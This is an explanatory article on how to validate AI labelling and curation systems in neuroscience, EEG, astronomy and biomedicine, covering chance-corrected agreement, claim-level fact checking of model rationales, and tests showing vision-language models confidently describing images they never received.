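These percentages are hard to judge without knowing what a worthless method would score. Most units on the flexible probe were noise, so a rule that labels every unit "noise" would agree with the experts on at least 63.1% of units. That figure could be as high as 76.3%, because SpikeAgent and the experts disagreed on another 13.2% of units, and Lin and colleagues don't report how many of those the experts called noise.

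Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall share of "good" and "noise" labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The rule that labels everything "noise" has a kappa of 0.

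To work out kappa for the flexible probe, suppose that all the disagreements were units the experts called good and SpikeAgent called noise. The experts then used "noise" for 63.1% of units and SpikeAgent for 76.3%. By chance, they would both say noise for 0.631 × 0.763 = 48.1% of units and both say good for 0.369 × 0.237 = 8.7%, so pₑ is about 0.569. That gives

κ = (0.868 − 0.569) / (1 − 0.569) ≈ 0.69

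Dividing the disagreements differently barely changes the result. The same calculation for the Neuropixels recording gives about 0.81. Raw agreement differed by four percentage points between the two recordings, but the gap looks larger after correcting for chance, because the flexible probe's many noise units made chance agreement more likely.

Kappa still doesn't show which kinds of mistake were made, and that matters more to a neuroscientist than the total number. Lin and colleagues don't state how many units they tested, but nearly all their percentages for the flexible probe correspond to whole numbers out of 38, and those for Neuropixels to whole numbers out of 130. If they tested 38 units from the flexible probe, SpikeAgent and the experts disagreed on five. The table shows the two extremes for how those five could split by kind.

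| The five disagreements | Good units kept | Noise units kept | Kappa | Score for always answering "noise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for the experts, noise for SpikeAgent | 9 of 14 | 0 of 24 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Noise for the experts, good for SpikeAgent | 9 of 9 | 5 of 29 | 0.69 | 76% |

In the first row, SpikeAgent discards more than a third of the neurons. In the second, it keeps every neuron, but more than a third of the units it passes on are noise. The first error would harm a study that counts neurons, while the second would do more harm to a study of how individual cells respond. The published figures are consistent with either case. Lin and colleagues note that the model tended to label ambiguous units as noise, which suggests the first case, but they were describing the other recording.

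The small samples also make these agreement rates uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 94% for 33 agreements out of 38, and from about 85% to 95% for 118 out of 130. Both intervals are probably too narrow to predict agreement on a new recording, because units from one animal and one probe share the same noise and quirks.

The two headline results also come from different set-ups. On the flexible probe, the model received images of the waveform and the histogram of inter-spike intervals, plus the SNR and ISI figures as text. On Neuropixels, it received only the two images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results match both headline figures, but when the set-ups are swapped, its agreement falls to 78.9% on the flexible probe and 77.7% on Neuropixels. A laboratory with a new kind of probe would not know in advance which set-up to choose, so it should not expect to match the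 headline figures.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with the experts was steadier when it saw only the waveform picture, at 89.5% and 88.5% of units. Adding the SNR and ISI information didn't reliably bring its labels closer to the experts'. Weaker models did much worse. Claude 3 Sonnet, given both images for the flexible probe, agreed with the experts on only 38.6% of units, well below the score for always answering "noise".

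### Comparing the model with individual experts

Lin and colleagues also report that pairs of experts agreed with each other on 77.8% to 83.3% of units, and they conclude that SpikeAgent is more consistent than people. SpikeAgent agreed with the consensus more often than the experts agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that it is the better curator, because a consensus is easier to agree with than another individual.

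Suppose three experts each label 90% of units correctly and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the time. The majority vote of all three is right about 97% of the time, because a single mistake gets outvoted. Now add a model that is also right 90% of the time. It agrees with the majority on

0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 ≈ 88%

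of units. The model is exactly as good as each expert, yet its 88% looks better than their 82%. These invented numbers are close to the published ones, so the published ones are compatible with a model that is no better than a single expert. A fair comparison would leave out one expert at a time and score both that expert and the model against the consensus of the others.

Lin and colleagues do compare GPT-4o with individual reviewers, and it matched them on 89.5% to 94.7% of units. But these figures can't describe the same reviewers and units as the 77.8%. With only two possible labels, two reviewers who each differ from the model on at most 10.5% of units can differ from each other on at most 21%, so they must agree on at least 79%. The experts' percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of units out of either 38 or 130. They probably come from another set of units, which may have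 been harder or easier.

Different models agreed with one another on up to 94.7% of units. This is useful to know if a laboratory wants the same answer every time, but it isn't evidence that the answer is right, because models can agree by sharing the same fault.

### The August 2026 review

In August 2026, a critical review of the SpikeAgent paper was available on Hypothesis, a service for annotating web pages. It was contributed through PaperStack, which collects reviews of preprints. The reviewer signed it, but PaperStack withheld the name because the preprint server doesn't allow reviewer names in comments. The reviewer didn't specify a version of the paper, but the review's figure numbers and percentages match the preprint of February 2025. No reply from Lin and colleagues appeared beside the review that month.

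The reviewer found it unclear how many experts contributed to the consensus, how they settled disagreements, and whether they also took part in the speed tests. These details affect how informative the 86.8% and 90.8% figures are. A majority vote of five independent experts is a fairly stable reference, but a consensus that two people reach through discussion may mostly reflect the view of the more confident person.

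Another concern is leakage, where information about the test items reaches the system beforehand. In their preprint, Lin and colleagues don't say whether the labelled example pictures in SpikeAgent's prompt came from the test recordings. If they did, the model could compare a test unit with examples from the same probe, with the same background noise and perhaps the same neighbouring neurons. A user with a new recording wouldn't have that help unless they labelled examples from it first. The examples matter, since Lin and colleagues found lower agreement when they left them out.

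The reviewer also objected to the narrow range of data, which came from one minute of a Neuropixels recording and two minutes from a flexible probe, each in a single mouse. Such short recordings also limit what the experts can detect. A contaminated unit that fires at random, on average once per second, produces about 60 intervals in one minute, of which 60 × 0.0015, or 0.09, are expected to be shorter than 1.5 milliseconds. Its histogram would almost certainly show no ISI violations, so neither the model nor the experts could detect the contamination from it. At ten spikes per second, about nine violations would appear. For slow units, the consensus therefore depends almost entirely on the shape of the waveform.

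Related systems have been tested more broadly. *SLAy-ing oversplitting errors in high-density electrophysiology spike sorting* reports about 85% agreement with human curators across several animal models, brain regions and probe designs. The paper's system decides which units to merge, so its score isn't directly comparable with SpikeAgent's, but the range of recordings makes it a better guide to what a new laboratory might see.

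Finally, the reviewer warned that the model and the experts could share the same systematic biases, and recommended a comparison with experimental ground truth or established quality-control tools. This is the most serious objection, because adding more experts and recordings would not answer it. A hybrid benchmark like the one at the Allen Institute would at least show whether SpikeAgent rejects neurons that are known to be present.

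### ICVision and the 97% figure

The validation of ICVision, the EEG labelling system, looks similar, but its details are much less clear. ElSayed and colleagues report testing it on 3,168 components from 124 datasets. One analyst with more than seven years' experience labelled each component, and a consensus review resolved discrepancies. ICVision reached a kappa of 0.677 against these labels, compared with 0.661 for the older classifier ICLabel.

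ElSayed and colleagues call this small improvement statistically meaningful, but they report no test or confidence interval. They also do not make clear how many components the kappa is based on. In one place they describe the evaluation as covering 124 images, and the label shares they give (35.5% muscle, 30.6% brain, 16.9% eye, 16.1% channel noise and 0.8% heart) match counts of 44, 38, 21, 20 and 1 out of 124. If the kappa also comes from 124 components, its standard error is about 0.05, roughly three times the difference between the two systems.

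The other agreement figures are inconsistent. ElSayed and colleagues state that ICVision's label matched the expert's exactly for 59% of components. Kappa is raw agreement corrected downward for chance, so 59% agreement can't produce a kappa of 0.677. They also state that ICVision, ICLabel and the human labels were unanimous for 67.6% of components, which would be impossible if ICVision and the human agreed on only 59%. Elsewhere they claim 95% agreement with expert consensus. The kappa and the shares of each label imply raw agreement of about 77%. A confusion matrix for the full set, which lists how often each expert label met each system label, would show the actual figure, but the one they print covers only the first 20 components.

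According to the abstract, expert reviewers rated over 97% of ICVision's outputs as interpretable and actionable. The results section reports that 85% of explanations were rated excellent and 12% acceptable "in reviewed cases", but doesn't give the number of reviewers or cases. These ratings measure plausibility, and a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong label. If the reviewed cases resembled the rest, ICVision's label differed from the expert's in about 23% of them, yet reviewers rejected only 3% of the explanations. In that case, at least one explanation in five would have supported a label the expert had not chosen and still been rated acceptable or better.

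Some of those labels may have been right and the expert wrong, and some components are ambiguous. A more informative study would report the ratings separately for correct and incorrect labels. If explanations of incorrect labels were rated nearly as highly as explanations of correct ones, readers could not use the explanations to catch mistakes.

### Volunteer votes and ambiguous galaxies

Astronomers often have too many images for experts to label, so they ask volunteers. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?*, Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues (2026) used votes from a public campaign that searched for ultra-faint dwarf galaxies, small companions of the Milky Way that help test theories of dark matter. More than 1,650 volunteers looked at 43,677 candidates from a survey of the southern sky, 2,600 simulated galaxies and 57 known ones. Each item received 25 votes.

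Volunteers are less skilled than professional astronomers, and a campaign takes a lot of work to design and run, but the votes show how ambiguous each item is. A candidate with 24 votes out of 25 is less ambiguous than one with 13, but a majority rule would give both the same label, and expert consensus usually hides the difference too.

Tanoglidis and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, a relatively cheap model, the same sets of plots and nearly the same written instructions as the volunteers. It labelled 12,599 candidates as dwarf galaxies. On clear cases, where more than 85% or fewer than 15% of volunteers had voted for a galaxy, it had 95% precision and 89% recall. Agreement was lower where the volunteers were divided.

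The 95% means that volunteers also saw a galaxy in 95% of the clear cases that the model labelled as one. The share that really are galaxies may be lower, because most candidates in such a search are spurious, and an artefact that looks like a galaxy to 22 volunteers may look like one to the model for the same reason. The known galaxies are a stronger reference, and the model recognised 55 of the 57. But earlier searches had already found those, so they are probably easier to recognise than undiscovered ones. Results on the simulated galaxies would have shown how recognition depends on brightness and distance, but Tanoglidis and colleagues don't report them.

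They also tested whether the confidence level the model gave each label showed which labels to trust. This would help astronomers follow up the best candidates first, since telescope time is scarce. Confidence rose with the share of volunteers who had voted for a galaxy, but the model gave high confidence to only 135 of the 12,599 candidates it labelled as galaxies, about 1%, which leaves the rest hard to rank.

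In the other method, Tanoglidis and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 4,000 candidates and counted how often it answered "dwarf". This count works as a probability only if it is calibrated. For example, about 80% of the candidates with eight "dwarf" answers out of ten should be galaxies.

Whether the model's counts looked calibrated depended on how the candidates were grouped. When they were grouped by the volunteers' votes, the model's average count followed the votes closely. When they were grouped by the model's own count, each group contained a wide mixture, including candidates that most volunteers had rejected. An astronomer with a new survey has only the model's count, so the second grouping is the one that matters in practice. Agreement can be good in the first grouping and poor in the second because junk is so common that even occasional mistakes on it produce many false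 candidates.

The model also explained each label, but Tanoglidis and colleagues did not evaluate these explanations. Their results can still help a tester choose which explanations to check. A random sample would contain many easy candidates, where almost any sensible reason fits. An astronomer would most want to rely on the explanation in the divided cases, so the tester should sample those heavily and report them separately.

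### What a validation should publish

Most of the uncertainty in these studies comes from missing details that would take little space to report. Researchers should state how many people labelled each item and release the individual labels as well as the consensus. Readers could then see which items were ambiguous and compare the model with each expert. Researchers should also explain how they combined the labels into a consensus, including how they handled ties and whether the raters discussed their answers or saw the model's.

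The confusion matrix should contain counts, not just percentages. A Good/Noise decision needs only four counts, which a reader can use to calculate kappa, the share of neurons lost, the share of noise kept and the score for always giving the most common answer. If some items were left out, such as those the raters disagreed on, the paper should also include a matrix for them.

The test data should come from sources that were not used to build the system. For spike sorting, the test recordings should come from different animals, and preferably different laboratories, than the examples in the prompt, because units from the same recording have too much in common. The developers should also settle the prompt, the inputs and the model before they see the test results. The SpikeAgent figures show that if developers try four set-ups and report the best one for each recording, the result can be around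 ten percentage points better than the same set-up achieves on other recordings.

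## Checking the facts an explanation states

After checking the labels, a tester can check whether the rationales' statements about the data are true. This doesn't require looking inside the model, and the tester can check many of the statements against the recording or the source paper without an expert.

One sentence can contain several statements. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a system for splitting claims, gives the example of a sentence reporting both a $50 billion stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%. Either half could be true without the other, so a single verdict on the sentence may be wrong. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports in its error analysis that when compound claims were not split, the checking model tended to accept them on evidence for only one part. A checker might likewise accept "The unit has a low SNR and many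 refractory violations" on evidence of the low SNR alone.

The tester splits the rationale into single claims and sorts them by how they could be checked. A program can recompute a measured value, such as a signal-to-noise ratio. To check a visual feature, such as a clean baseline, the tester needs a written definition that someone else could apply to the same picture. To check a comparison, the tester needs both the value and the threshold or example the model compared it with. Background knowledge, such as how soon a neuron can fire again, has to be checked against a textbook or a paper.

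The tester then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A claim is unverifiable if the tester has no source that could settle it, though it may well be true. The tester leaves the rationale's conclusion ("so the unit is noise") off the list of claims, because whether the facts justify that label is a question of reasoning validity.

### A spike-unit rationale, claim by claim

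The following rationale is invented, but its SNR and ideal range come from a sample that Lin and colleagues published for SpikeAgent. The system has labelled the unit Noise.

> The SNR of 3.71 is below the ideal range of 4.5 to 5.0. The waveform has a clear biphasic shape and is consistent with the good examples, but 3% of the inter-spike intervals are shorter than 1.5 milliseconds, and a single neuron cannot fire that fast.

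| Claim | Kind | What could settle it | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SNR is 3.71 | Measured value | Recomputing it from the recording | Supported |
| That is below the ideal range of 4.5 to 5.0 | Comparison with a threshold | The prompt or the laboratory's protocol | Supported |
| The waveform has a clear biphasic shape | Visual feature | A written definition of "biphasic" | Unverifiable so far |
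| It is consistent with the good examples | Comparison with examples | An agreed measure of similarity | Unverifiable |
| 3% of intervals are shorter than 1.5 ms | Measured value | Counting them from the spike times | Contradicted (0.9%) |
| A single neuron cannot fire that fast | Background knowledge | A neuroscience textbook | Supported |

Even the SNR claim can be checked against either the figure in the prompt or a value recomputed from the recording. The first check shows whether the model copied the number correctly, and the second shows whether the number is right. If an earlier step in the pipeline miscalculated the SNR, the claim could pass the first check and fail the second. The tester should also set a tolerance beforehand, because the recomputed value depends slightly on which stretch of the recording is used to estimate the noise.

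The tester has to find out where the ideal range of 4.5 to 5.0 came from. If it is in neither the prompt nor the protocol, the model may have made it up. The meaning of "ideal" is also unclear, because another SpikeAgent reviewer called an SNR of 5.69 excellent, although that value too is outside the range. The range presumably works as a minimum, and the tester should confirm this before marking any claim that relies on it.

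"Biphasic" means that the voltage swings one way and then the other. To make this checkable, a laboratory could require that the average waveform, after its main trough, rise above the baseline by at least 20% of the trough's depth. The 20% threshold is arbitrary, but anyone can apply it and get the same answer. A definition written after reading the rationales would be less useful, since the tester could adjust it until the model was right.

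The comparison with the good examples is harder to turn into a checkable claim. It could refer to the width of the spike, its symmetry or the spread of the individual traces, and the examples may differ from one another in all of these. A tester could compute the correlation between the unit's average waveform and each example's, but a high correlation would support the claim only if the comparison was about the average waveform's shape, so it is more honest to leave the claim marked as unverifiable.

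### Claim precision and coverage

This way of scoring text comes from research on long factual writing. Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as FActScore, a measure of "factual precision", and later papers such as *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) cite it. In the usual procedure, described in *DecMetrics* (2025), a system splits a text into atomic claims, checks each one against an outside source and combines the results. Kamalov applied the same idea to model-written reports about patients.

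Claim precision is the share of a rationale's claims that the evidence supports. If S, C and U are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unverifiable claims, there are two ways to calculate it:

precision with unverifiable claims dropped = S / (S + C)

precision with unverifiable claims counted as failures = S / (S + C + U)

The rationale above has three supported claims, one contradicted and two unverifiable, so it scores 3/4 = 0.75 by the first formula and 3/6 = 0.50 by the second. The next table shows how small changes affect the scores.

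| Change | Unverifiable dropped | Unverifiable as failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The tester defines "biphasic" and the unit meets the definition | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| The model writes "some intervals look short" instead of "3%" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The model adds five true textbook facts about neurons | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The tester leaves the two SNR claims as one | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Leaving unverifiable claims out of the score rewards vagueness, because a model whose only error is a false figure could get a perfect score by replacing that figure with a phrase nobody can check. Counting unverifiable claims as failures removes that incentive, but it also penalises a model when a claim can't be checked because the tester didn't define a term. A validation should report both scores and the number of unverifiable claims.

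Padding a rationale with textbook facts raises its score under both formulas, so it helps to score background claims separately from claims about the unit. The last row of the table shows that splitting the same text into a different number of claims changes its score, a problem that *DecMetrics* also raises. Two systems' scores are comparable only if the tester split their rationales by the same rules.

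A rationale can also score well by leaving out whatever is inconvenient. Coverage measures this:

coverage = decisive items stated correctly / decisive items in the record

A decisive item is evidence that a specialist would need to settle the label. The specialist should list these items before seeing the rationale. In the example, suppose the list is the SNR, the refractory violations, the waveform shape and the unit's silence for most of the recording. The rationale is right about the SNR and, under the new definition, the shape. It misstates the violations and omits the silence, so its coverage is 2/4 = 0.5. The list contains the evidence that should settle the decision, which may differ from what the model used.

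### Errors in automatic splitting and checking

Splitting thousands of rationales into claims by hand is impractical, so researchers usually have a language model do it. Recent hand checks suggest that the resulting claims are mostly sound. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 randomly chosen segments. In five, the meaning had changed slightly, and in three, a compound claim had been only partly split. Correcting the splits changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the original response, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, for instance because they began with "it".

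Even a rare distortion can matter if it corrects an error in the text being checked. *DecMetrics* gives an example in which the splitter changes a false statement about a man's birth into a true one, so the text scores better than it should. In spike curation, a rationale might give the SNR as 7.31, and a splitter with access to the correct value, 3.71, might write that instead. Keeping the reference data away from the splitter would prevent this. A model that tries to repair its own bad splits sometimes creates new compound claims, according to *CREDENCE*.

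Errors can also arise when the sub-claims are checked. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim improved the final verdicts when each sub-claim had its own matching evidence and a reliable label. With coarse evidence or noisy labels, splitting could leave the verdicts unchanged or make them worse. A checker should therefore receive the SNR calculation for the SNR claim and the spike times for the interval claim, not the whole output folder for both.

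Models that check claims against papers may also be weak at finding contradictions, the most important part of the job. Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, gave four models a long questionnaire on each of 24 papers about a virus and breast cancer. GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5 Nano, gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of experts, and invented facts were rare. But finding contradictions within a paper was among the models' most persistent weaknesses. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the size of the weakness may have changed.

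The most serious failure in these studies is a checker that misses claims entirely. Kamalov's pipeline extracted claims from 51,200 reports and compared them with the data given to the writing models. Many of the claims were about direction, meaning whether a feature raised or lowered the patient's predicted risk. In a sample of the reports, the pipeline found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while two language models acting as judges found 8,615. One of the judges, Claude Fable 5.1, also annotated 50 reports in detail, and a physician confirmed every annotation. Twenty-seven of those reports contained a wrong direction or a false statement about the patient, such as the wrong sex, and the pipeline flagged none of them.

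Kamalov also sent failed claims back to the writing model for up to three rounds of revision. This worked for claims the pipeline could recognise. Statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were correct 41% of the time when three small open models filled in a template, and 69% of the time when the pipeline also checked their answers. Direction claims hardly improved, from 87% correct in unconstrained reports to 88% in checked ones. The share of reports with at least one direction error fell from 57% to 42%, but this makes the checking look much more effective than it was, because the checked reports were shorter and made an average of 5.6 direction claims instead of 8.8.

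A tester can guard against this by splitting a random sample of rationales into claims by hand and counting how many the automatic splitter missed. The tester can also plant errors in some rationales, for example by changing 3.71 to 5.71, and publish how many the checker caught.

### Linking each value to its evidence

Checking takes much less time if the system records where it found each value. *Agentic Biomedical Curation* lists fabricated identifiers and invented quotations among the typical errors of curation agents. A short program can catch some of these by looking up the identifier or searching the cited paper for the quoted words. The paper favours such fixed checks because people who have to review everything tend to start approving it without reading it.

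*Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes Beaver, a harness (the instructions, tools and control code around a model) that turns papers on Alzheimer's disease trials into database records. Beaver fills in each record in four stages, beginning with facts about the whole paper and ending with the results for each treatment group. It also records the passage, table or figure that supports each value.

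When values appear only in a plot, Beaver draws calibrated gridlines over the image and reads the points against them. One trial reported its main outcome as curves over several visits. For this trial, Beaver produced 80 rows, the same number as the expert reference, while the strongest competing agent produced 15, all for the final visit. Beaver's evidence notes state that it read the values from the gridlines, so a curator can repeat the reading.

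Zhang and Liu score the records with the Gold-Referenced Attribute Score (GRAS). A program pairs each row of the expert reference with the most similar row from the system and averages the scores of 20 attributes, such as the drug name and the measured change. Some attributes need an exact match, but numbers earn partial credit:

score = max(0, 1 − |x̂ − x| / |x|)

where x is the expert's value and x̂ the system's. Recording a change of 2.0 points when the expert recorded 2.5 earns 0.8. A reference row that the system missed stays in the average and lowers it.

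Beaver scored 81.0 out of 100. Codex, the strongest competing agent, scored 58.6 with the same underlying model, GPT-5.4. Copilot CLI, which Beaver is built on, scored 57.4. Zhang and Liu claim in their abstract that Beaver leads by over 23 points, which is true of its lead over Copilot CLI (23.6) but not over Codex (22.4). An automatic process had used eight of the test's 23 papers to improve Beaver, so it would probably score lower on new papers.

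GRAS measures agreement with expert records, and it resembles coverage more than claim precision. A system could add invented results without losing points, because extra rows that match nothing in the reference aren't penalized. GRAS also doesn't score the evidence links. Removing them lowered the score to 70.7, but Zhang and Liu suggest this was because the links made failures easier to diagnose while the automatic process was improving Beaver. Nobody scored whether each linked passage supports its value. Tan, Li and Gahegan (2026) come closer to this with SciTrue, which links each part of a scientific claim to a source. They had people evaluate 300 of its attributions and report high accuracy.

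A link can be correct and still leave a value unsupported. If Beaver has no figure for the number of patients observed in a group, its clean-up code fills in the number randomised. The paper may well state that number, but patients drop out of trials, so the number observed may be lower. Someone who follows the link would find the same figure in the paper, but given as the number randomised. A record should therefore distinguish values the system read from those it calculated or assumed.

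The same issue arises with written definitions in the Cell Ontology, a reference catalogue of cell types that many biology databases share. Its editors now use language models to draft definitions with references. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking agent called CLARA, built on a literature-search agent by Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024). CLARA retrieves a definition's references, splits the definition into assertions and checks whether the literature supports or contradicts each one. For example, the definition of one type of lung cell contains separate assertions that the cell sits in the lining of the air sacs, that it secretes surfactant (a fluid that coats the lining), and that it does so through a particular organelle.

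In a pilot with 689 assertions, CLARA's precision and recall were both above 0.9. These figures measure the accuracy of the checker's verdicts, not the share of the ontology's assertions that are true. They are hard to interpret because Tan and colleagues don't say how many of the assertions were faulty or which verdict they counted as positive. If "supported" was the positive verdict and 630 of the 689 assertions were well supported, a checker that marked everything "supported" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.91 (630/689) without catching any errors. Recall on unsupported assertions would be more informative. Tan and colleagues call the evaluation initial and plan a more extensive one. Human editors still review every definition.

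An assertion supported by a reference may also not hold as widely as the definition implies. Earlier versions of the Cell Ontology placed taste receptor cells in the tongue. A paper on mice would support this placement, but insects have taste receptor cells and no tongue. The editors now record which species have which cell types so a program can flag such conflicts. Similarly, a spike-sorting rationale might cite a paper for its SNR threshold even though that paper used a different kind of probe.

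### Accurate but unfaithful rationales

Claim scores compare a rationale with the data without using the label, so they cannot show what produced the label.

A model could reject the invented unit described earlier and cite its low SNR of 3.4, or accept it and cite its clean baseline and lack of refractory violations. Both rationales would have a claim precision of 1, even if the wording of the prompt had determined the label. Requiring high coverage would make the model mention all three features either way, but the reader still could not tell which of them, if any, had affected the decision.

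Accurate figures copied from the prompt don't show that a decision is correct. A model that classifies astronomical objects, for example, can restate every catalogue value without error and still choose the wrong class. Evidence links don't show it either, because a system can choose a value first and then look for a passage to support it.

A model can make true statements about a picture without using it. If 90% of the units that reach curation have a quiet baseline, a model that always writes "the baseline is quiet" will be right for 90% of them.

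## Testing whether the model used the image

A tester can check whether a model used an image by changing the image and running the model again. If the tester deletes the waveform image, or replaces it with another unit's, and the model returns the same label and much the same description, then the image had little influence on either, even if the description was accurate.

### From pixels to tokens

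A language model represents each piece of text, or token, as a list of numbers, and an image has to reach the model in the same form. In the usual design, as *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a vision encoder computes a list of numbers for each small patch of the image. A trained conversion step called a projection then turns these lists into image tokens, which the language model processes alongside the words. The language model never works on the pixels, so it cannot recover a detail that the encoder lost.

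A hypothetical ISI histogram shows how this could happen. It covers 0 to 10 milliseconds in 560 pixels, and each token represents a square 28 pixels wide. Each token then spans half a millisecond, and the refractory period fits into three columns of tokens. The bar for two ISI violations might be only a few pixels high, a small part of the area its token represents.

Figures with many panels make this worse. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen et al., 2026), a test that uses such figures, limited the images it sent to outside services to about 2.1 million pixels. At that size, each panel of a figure with 12 equal panels gets roughly 420 by 420 pixels.

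To read the height of a peak, the model has to locate the top of the curve, relate it to the tick marks and read their labels, and each step can fail. A small error in position gives the wrong number of microvolts, and one misread label makes every value on that axis wrong. Counting points is difficult when they overlap. D'Souza and colleagues cite tests on materials-science plots in which models identified the axes, the legend and the overall trend, but left out or invented data points where the plot was dense.

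A model can also describe what is typical instead of what the image shows. Descriptions of sharp waveforms often mention a clean baseline, so a model trained on many of them may write "clean baseline" even when the baseline in the plot is noisy.

### Reading errors on scientific figures

Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, tested eight models on 250 bar, line and pie charts from scientific papers. They asked ordinary questions, questions that contained a wrong value, and questions about a label they had blurred. The table gives results for the two strongest models.

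| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 76% | 89% |
| Calculating from chart values | 83% | 79% |
| Comparing | 78% | 90% |
| Analysing patterns | 72% | 70% |
| Rejecting a wrong value in the question (score from 0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Rejecting false claims in the caption (score from 0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Admitting that a blurred label was unreadable | 8% | 71% |

The two models read charts about equally well but behaved very differently when the evidence was missing. In one chart, Oamen and colleagues blurred the label "Academic Funding" and asked about it. GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that was not in the chart. When a blurred label could not be worked out from context, GPT-5.2 invented an answer 96% of the time. It mentioned blurred elements more often in open descriptions (23%) than in answers to direct questions (8%). This is a concern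 for curation because a curation prompt asks a direct question about each unit.

Weaker models often followed the text instead of the image. When the caption contained false claims, Phi-4 Multimodal repeated them in 95% of cases. A spike-sorting prompt that gives the wrong SNR could mislead a model in the same way.

Rotating the figure lowered the quality of the descriptions by an average of 19.4 points out of 100, while added noise made almost no difference. Oamen and colleagues write that showing the figure within its full page lowered most models' scores by only 2 to 5 points. Their table shows a larger drop for seven of the eight models, including a fall from 91.6 to 77.8 for GPT-5.2, although the page scores come from a subset of the figures. It is therefore safer to give a model an upright, cropped plot than a page from a report.

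A model can also read a figure accurately but look at the wrong part of it. Lu and colleagues describe a question about mouse cells in which a Qwen3.5 model picked the human group and read its plot accurately. They checked the facts in 15 models' answers to 251 questions and found errors in many answers that were correct overall. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the most accurate model, chose the right option 190 times, and 16 of those answers (8%) contained an explicit factual error. For Molmo2-8B, the least accurate model, 57% of correct answers contained one. In every model, the most common errors were in the final reading, comparison or calculation.

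These results don't cover the strongest current models. OpenAI and Google have announced successors to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Lu and colleagues tested mostly small or open models. They used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, only to grade the answers.

### Answers without an image

Some models describe an image when they haven't received one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call this a mirage. They distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to something it did receive.

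Phantom-0 measures how often mirages occur. It has 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, tissue slides and circuit diagrams. Each question came without an image and did not mention that the image was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each response acknowledged the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage.

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. When no image was provided, they still gave confident descriptions over 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with the appropriate anatomical details. A reader could not have told from either answer alone that the slide was missing.

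Ordinary prompt wording made mirages more common. After Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions. Stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rate sharply. A curation prompt is likely to contain similar wording because it has to describe what the picture shows.

Mirages can also be biased in one direction. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing any images, 200 times for each kind. Overall, it reported diseases more often than normal findings. If a plotting script failed for part of a recording, the invented labels might likewise be biased towards Noise, and the missing plots would then look like a stretch of poor data.

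The exact rates depend on the judging rule. Under the rule for Phantom-0, a response that recited textbook facts without describing any image would count as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which tries to train models not to produce mirages, found that both of its model judges overestimated the mirage rate compared with human labels.

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples with related, unrelated or blank images and found mirage rates in the same range, from 57.3% to 75.0%. They lowered the rate to 7.5% by using a separate vision model to measure how well the image matches the question, so that the system can withhold an answer when they don't match. This check would probably catch a blank file in a spike-sorting pipeline, but not another unit's waveform, which matches the question just as well as the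 correct one.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard image and video benchmarks with the images and videos removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

They then trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not encountered, it scored higher than all the leading vision-language models, and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

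The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because its training questions came from the same benchmark as the test. It could learn which answers tend to go with which wording, while a radiologist taking the test had no such chance. This is also why the result matters for validation, since it means a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that a model can read X-rays. A model can also describe a lung convincingly without having received an X-ray.

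The 70% to 80% figure has a similar limitation. The multiple-choice prompts required the model to select an answer, so it could not decline without breaking the instructions. They also named the benchmark, and Asadi and colleagues found that naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, possibly because parts of the benchmark were in its training data. The figure therefore measures how well a model can answer from the text alone. A model that can do this may still use the image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

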